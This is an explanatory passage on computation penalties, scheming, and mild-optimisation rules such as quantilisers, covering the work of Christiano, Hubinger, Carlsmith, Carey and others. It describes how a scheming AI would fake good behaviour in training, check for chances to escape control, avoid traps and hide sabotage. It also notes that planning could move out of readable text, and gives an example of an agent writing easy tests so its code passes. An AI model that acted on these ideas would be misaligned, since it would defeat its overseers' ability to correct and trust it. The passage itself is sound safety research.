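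### Penalties that favour another search

If the penalty on time is too weak, training may favour a program that searches for a solution over the solution itself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in which the penalty grows by one bit each time a program's running time quadruples, which is half the speed prior's rate.

Suppose the developers want a program that is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps. A program's score is its length plus one bit for each quadrupling of its running time, and training favours lower scores. Since 2²⁰⁰⁰ is 4¹⁰⁰⁰, the intended program scores 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits. But the developers can only test whether a program does the job, and the test is simple to describe. A very short program could therefore try other programs in order of their score under the ordinary speed prior, which adds one bit per doubling, and run the first that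 passes. The intended program scores 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 bits under that prior, so the search finds it after about 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps. At one bit per quadrupling, those steps add 1,500 bits to the search program's score. Its total is about 500 bits lower than the intended program's, so the penalty favours the search.

The outcome changes with the strength of the penalty. The table ignores the length of the search program.

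| Cost of doubling the running time | Cost of the intended program | Cost of searching for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 2,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 1 bit | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 2 bits | 5,000 bits | 6,000 bits |

The speed prior is exactly strong enough to remove the advantage of this brute-force search, but it can still favour a cleverer search over the program that search finds. If a method could find a 1,000-bit program in only 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, its penalty under the speed prior would be about 500 bits, while the penalty for the program it found would be at least 1,000 bits.

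An agent that delegates its search does so to escape a penalty on its own computation. In Christiano's example, training produces delegation because it scores better, without any agent trying to escape the penalty. The inner search then chooses the final program by its own criterion, which may put more weight on speed than the developers' penalty did. This is harmless if the developers' test is perfect, but if the test is only approximate, the inner search may find a program that passes it without doing what they wanted.

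Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* raises a related problem for penalties on circuit size, measured in logic gates. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises his proof sketch. If a model could become deceptive on some task, then one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit is deceptive. The smallest circuit may contain a search of its own, and the fastest search for a method does not generally find the fastest method. Someone hurrying to catch a train takes the first reasonable route they think of, because looking for the shortest would take longer than it saved. An inner search that must finish quickly may likewise settle for a simple program, and simple programs may be the deceptive ones. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* does not fully accept the proof.

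James Lucassen looked for a penalty that the winning program would also apply in its own searches. According to the review, he had little success. When he modelled the inner search as running many programs in parallel, small changes abruptly changed which program won. Another version let a circuit use each intermediate result only once. This would pass the penalty on to every part of the circuit, but the circuit would probably be unable to generalise.

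### How much computation scheming takes

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, estimates how much extra computation such scheming takes. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether it could escape human control, while people try to trap it with fake opportunities. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage too.

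Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten of these steps, it uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards the task. He compares this with the parameters a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. By another of his estimates, the saving might be no more than 50 parameters, because a model that already represents about 10¹⁵ concepts can point to any of them with 50 bits.

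Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer more than its simpler goal helps. He compares the share of computation used by the extra reasoning with the share of parameters saved by the simpler goal, and assumes that training treats the two percentages as roughly comparable. Under the speed prior, which penalises time logarithmically, the simpler goal would help more than the extra reasoning hurts. Running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, while a simpler goal might save 50 bits. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore doesn't support a logarithmic penalty on time.

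Ordinary training may also not behave like either calculation. One participant in the forum debate objected that training adjusts the parameters of a neural network whose size and running time stay fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths and speeds. A schemer in such a network computes no more than an honest model does, so any disadvantage of scheming has to appear as worse performance on the task.

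Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and lists cases it may not cover. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning. The calculation also applies to a single pass through the network. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens makes about 10,000 passes, so with the same figures it could take 100 million steps. If it decided only once to scheme and carried the conclusion forward, the decision would use 0.00001% of those steps, less than the share of parameters that Carlsmith allows for a simpler goal. Checking for traps and hiding sabotage would take more steps, possibly many more than the decision itself.

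Even if scheming puts a model at a net disadvantage, training may not be precise enough to respond to it. Carlsmith thinks differences this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when developers stop training. Taking all his arguments together, he estimated a probability of about 25% that the standard training methods of the time would produce a schemer, assuming the model was goal-directed, understood its situation and was somewhat above human level.

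### Making hidden reasoning more expensive

Developers could try to make scheming a greater disadvantage in training. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to recognise. A schemer may get caught if it thinks too little about the traps, but thinking too much about them makes it do worse at its task. Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

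Hubinger doubts that strong pressure for speed would be competitive, because of double descent. As developers make a network larger, its performance on new data can improve, then worsen until the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then improve again. If size stands for computation, choosing the fastest program that fits the data means choosing the network at the worst point. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* replies that the number of layers may be a better measure of speed, and that networks with different numbers of layers can perform equally well. Carlsmith also mentions the objection that current models do not fit their training data perfectly, so they may not be near the worst point.

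Length penalties in training already push language models to compute less, but Peng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues measured the penalties' effects on accuracy and length, not on hidden aims. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured cheating, but they varied how long already trained models reasoned, so their results do not show which programs training under a penalty would favour.

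A length penalty also counts only the tokens a model writes, so it penalises scheming in the written reasoning but not scheming inside the network's layers. A strong length penalty could therefore favour models that do more of their planning where nobody can see it, which would work against Carlsmith's suggestion of making models plan in readable text.

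## Penalised search compared with satisficing, quantilising and fixed limits

A computation penalty is one of several ways to stop a planning agent from searching for the best plan it can find. A designer can also set a score that is good enough, make the agent choose partly at random, cap the number of plans it examines, or penalise it for departing from default behaviour. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in how they handle a harmful plan with a high apparent score.

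### How each rule chooses

A satisficer accepts the first plan whose apparent score reaches a fixed level. This guarantees only that the apparent score is at least that level, so a plan that scores far above it is as acceptable as one that just reaches it.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, which might give each plan the probability that a person would carry it out. It ranks the plans by apparent score, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Selecting by score steers the agent towards good results, while sampling from the trusted distribution steers it towards predictable ways of getting them.

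Under a fixed limit, the agent draws n plans and keeps the best. If it draws at random, it has a safety guarantee. When a plan has probability p of being drawn each time, the agent chooses it with probability at most n × p, because it can't choose a plan it hasn't drawn.

A departure cost penalises the agent for behaving differently from a default distribution. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, have the agent choose a probability p(x) for each plan x to maximise

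Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where U(x) is the plan's score, p₀(x) is its default probability, and a larger β makes departures less costly. The second sum is zero when the agent follows the default and grows as it concentrates on plans that the default makes unlikely. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)). With β near zero the agent follows the default, and as β grows it approaches a maximiser.

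Ortega and Braun assume that the penalty for narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on how improbable the result is, rises with that improbability, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions. Halving the possibilities twice, for example, incurs twice the penalty of halving them once.

### The same 1,011 plans under each rule

In the earlier example, 1,000 ordinary plans score 0.8, ten honest improvements score 0.9 and one harmful plan scores 1.0. In the table, all 1,011 plans are equally likely under the trusted or default distribution.

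| Rule | Setting | Chance of an honest improvement | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Accept 0.8 or more | 1% | 0.1% |
| Satisficing | Accept 0.9 or more | 91% | 9% |
| Quantilising | q = 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Quantilising | q = 0.01 | 90% | 10% |
| Fixed limit | Best of 10 draws | 9% | 1% |
| Fixed limit | Best of 100 draws | 57% | 9% |
| Fixed limit | Best of 1,000 draws | 37% | 63% |
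| Departure cost | β = 10 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Departure cost | β = 50 | 6% | 90% |

None of the rules makes an honest improvement likely without a substantial chance of harm. Satisficing and quantilising do best, with about ten honest improvements for every harmful choice, the same ratio as in the world. The satisficer that accepts 0.9 or more behaves exactly like an agent with a moderate computation penalty.

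The departure cost does worst here. Raising β always favours the plan that scores 1.0 over the plans that score 0.9, so the chance of an honest improvement peaks at about 14%. This happens at a β of about 35, when the chance of harm is already 43%.

Ortega and Braun also prove that as β grows, the exponential rule becomes indistinguishable from taking the best of β draws. The two can differ greatly at smaller β. In this world, the exponential rule with a β of 50 has a 90% chance of harm, while the best of 50 draws is harmful 5% of the time. Taking the best of several draws depends only on how the plans rank, but the exponential rule also depends on how far apart their scores are.

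### The quantiliser's bound

Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser keeps plans with a total probability of q and scales them up until they total 1, which means dividing by q. Plans it discards get zero, and a plan on the boundary may keep only part of its probability. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

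Now let h(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of choosing from the trusted distribution, or 10 times when q is 0.1.

A bound on the multiple can still permit a lot of harm. Suppose the harmful plan is really worth −100, so its hidden harm is 101. A random choice from the 1,011 plans then has an expected harm of about 0.1. Quantilising at q = 0.1 raises this to 1.0, the full amount the bound allows, because the harmful plan is in the top tenth. The average apparent score rises only from 0.801 to 0.812.

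Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee under these assumptions. Carey (2019) restates the result in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Suppose an adversary can hide harm in any plan, as long as the average harm under the trusted distribution stays below some limit. The adversary does best by hiding all of it in the plan whose probability the agent has raised most. For a maximiser in the world of 1,011 plans, that plan is 1,011 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A quantiliser raises the probabilities of its top plans by a common factor, so none of them is a better target than another.

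### What the trusted distribution has to be like

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is fairly safe. Carey justifies this assumption by arguing that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score if their demonstrations respect it. For example, a person who never mentions pedestrians but always drives around them still shows that pedestrians should be avoided.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has checked that apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are a natural source, but a planner that strings actions together at random lacks that basis for trust, and most of its plans may be things no person would do.

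The derivation also assumes that the score leaves out only harm. Suppose half the plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful plans score slightly higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only from them and loses 100 every time. Carey works out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the score leaves out.

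| Hidden benefits | Hidden harms | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | Quantilising |
| Unlimited | Limited | Maximising or imitating the demonstrations |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitating the demonstrations |

In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a general-purpose autonomous agent belongs in the last row because its actions could have enormous effects in either direction. Quantilising suits narrower tasks where it is enough to perform slightly better than a human and the AI does not make large unseen benefits rarer. Carey leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

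Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a harm requires ten particular choices in a row, an agent that quantilises each choice separately with q = 0.1 can make the whole sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilisers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the rule to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

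Carey tested quantilising on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the score rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which the player can earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

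In all three tasks, an agent trained only on the score scored highly but had poor real performance, and the quantilisers did better. Quantilising with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, but the guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, and these were approximations based on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

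### Equivalent plans and extreme scores

Adding equivalent plans affects the rules in different ways. The table shows the chance of harm in the original world and in three variations that each change one thing.

| Rule | Original world | 10,000 ordinary plans | Every score ten times as high | Harmful plan scores 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept 0.9 or more | 9% | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |
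| Quantilising, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Best of 100 draws | 9% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Departure cost, β = 10 | 0.7% | 0.07% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Computation penalty, c = 0.0005 | 9% | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

With ten times as many ordinary plans, a maximiser still finds the harmful one, but it needs 10,011 draws on average instead of 1,011. The satisficer also searches longer without becoming safer, because ordinary plans never reach its level. Under quantilising and the departure cost, the extra plans take a share of the probability, so the agent is less likely to choose the harmful plan. With a computation penalty, the extra plans make improvements so rare that the agent keeps its first plan.

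Dilution can also increase the risk. Suppose the steps of the harmful plan can go in 100 different orders, and the distribution counts each order as a separate plan. Now 100 of the 1,110 plans are harmful, and quantilising at q = 0.1 picks one of them 90% of the time. Merging equivalent plans would bring the chance back to 1%. Safety therefore depends on how the distribution counts plans, unless its probabilities come from something independent of the count, such as how often people do each thing.

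Ties raise a similar problem. At q = 0.1, the quantiliser can include the top 11 plans and about 90 of the 1,000 ordinary ones. Carey's definition allows it to order tied plans arbitrarily, so it might always include the same 90, giving each ten times its original probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the leftover probability among all the tied plans in proportion to their original probabilities, so each ordinary plan becomes slightly less likely than it was originally. The choice of method makes no difference if the tied plans really are equivalent, but if one has a hidden fault, arbitrary ordering could make the quantiliser ten times as likely to choose it, which the formula prevents.

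The last two columns show how the rules respond to larger numbers. Quantilising and the fixed limit use only the ranking, so an extremely high score has no more effect than one just above the others. The departure cost and the computation penalty are set against the size of the gain, so a large enough error in the score outweighs them.

### Plans that build a maximiser

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* and Arbital both object that a satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximiser. Quantilising partly answers this objection. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If people would respond to a task by building a maximiser one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 1,000, however high the plan scores. But this protection depends on the plan being unusual, and building an optimiser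 may be common if the trusted distribution comes from the work of AI engineers.

### Whether the loss of performance is worthwhile

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, April 2025) discusses satisficers and quantilisers as ways of making an agent optimise less strongly. The rationale is that exploiting a flaw in the score takes more optimisation than doing the task properly. But limiting optimisation uniformly restricts the agent's ability to make and carry out plans, including harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the loss of performance would be significant, and they do not expect the added safety to justify it.

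In the world of 1,011 plans, for example, a quantiliser with a 1% chance of harm ends up with an ordinary plan 89% of the time. Arbital adds that a quantiliser would tend to fall short of a good long-term outcome that is very unlikely without the agent's help.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a related objection about models that generate text or actions resembling their training data. Quantilising such a model adds few bits of optimisation for the computation it takes. Picking from the top thousandth of outputs gives about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, but finding each such output takes roughly 1,000 samples. Another 10 bits would raise that to about a million. Using a larger model is probably a better way to improve performance. One reply is that quantilisers are meant to be safer than other kinds of system when the training data is safe and the task needs only light filtering,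 not to make generative models safer.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of limiting optimisation remain untested in frontier AI systems, so their conclusion is a forecast. The exception they name is a training method that limits how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning and uses an overseer's approval to judge whether each step looks sensible. For example, a programming agent that writes its own tests might otherwise learn to write easy ones so that its later code passes. If training rewards the tests only for how useful they look to the overseer, the agent gains nothing from making them easy. Their main objection also applies less to a computation penalty, because it lets an agent search longer when it expects a large improvement. But the table shows that this flexibility also leads the agent to the harmful plan when the stakes rise.

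*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a limit on optimisation is necessary because nobody can fully specify the goal people have in mind. Developers therefore can't know how the score and the goal diverge among the most extreme plans, so they can't locate in advance the point beyond which more optimisation makes things worse. Its main disagreement with DeepMind is over how far better supervision can correct the score. A difficulty with the argument is that developers also can't be sure a particular limit is below that point.

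Some researchers would remove maximising from the goal. In an aspiration-based design, people give the agent a target, such as an expected score of exactly 0.85. The agent can achieve any expected score between the lowest and highest possible by mixing a plan that exceeds the target with one that falls short. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers targets on several measures at once, such as a delivery robot's average journey time and average battery use.

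Supporters of satisficing argue that it lets designers select for safety. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly identical ones, will maximise a score, but many will meet a target. The designer can then choose among those that meet it by separate criteria, such as how much a policy changes its surroundings.

The target alone does not exclude harm. In the world of 1,011 plans, an agent can meet a target of 0.85 by choosing an ordinary plan half the time and an honest improvement half the time, or by choosing an ordinary plan three-quarters of the time and the harmful plan one-quarter of the time. Whether it risks harm depends on the criteria it uses to choose between these mixtures. If the agent optimises those criteria to the extreme, flaws in them could cause the same trouble as flaws in the score.

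### Combining a rule with a price

A fixed limit is the easiest rule to combine with a computation penalty. In the world of 1,011 plans, an agent with a penalty of 0.0005 per draw and a limit of 20 draws has a 1.8% chance of harm and an 18% chance of an honest improvement. Without the limit, those chances rise to 9% and 91%.

The penalty can also determine how many draws to make. In an example from Ortega and Braun, values range from 1 to 10, and the average best value rises more and more slowly as the sample grows. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best sample size is 35. The penalty can also set a satisficer's acceptable level, as it does in the ticket machine example.

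If the agent draws plans independently from a trusted distribution, a computation penalty gives a bound much like the quantiliser's. An agent that makes m draws on average will draw a plan of probability p an average of m × p times, so its chance of choosing that plan is at most m × p. Its expected harm is therefore at most m times that of the trusted distribution. In the world of 1,011 plans, an agent under a moderate penalty makes 92 draws on average, and 92/1,011 is 9%, exactly its chance of harm. A designer can calculate a bound in advance using the limit on average search length that Hay and colleagues proved. Here, perfect information is worth 1 to an agent that starts with nothing, so a penalty of 0.01 guarantees at most 100 draws on average. The bound does not hold if the agent chooses what to examine by some other method, such as trying the simplest plans first.

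A quantiliser can use a penalty to save computation without relying on it for safety. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 plans from the trusted distribution, ranks them and picks one at random from the top 100. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and the same limit holds if the agent draws a million plans and picks from the top 100,000. The random choice has to be a fixed part of the program, because an agent free to maximise its score would take the best plan it had drawn.

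A departure cost, unlike a computation penalty, does not depend on how much the agent computes. An agent that examines all 1,011 plans, ignores the results and picks one at random has no departure cost. An agent that goes straight to the harmful plan uses almost no computation but departs a long way from the default. At a β of 10, always choosing that plan has a departure cost of log(1,011)/10, or about 0.69, while its score is only 0.2 higher than an ordinary plan's. If the default makes a harmful plan unlikely and the plan's score is not too extreme, a departure cost can therefore discourage the plan even when it is quick to find, which a computation penalty cannot do.
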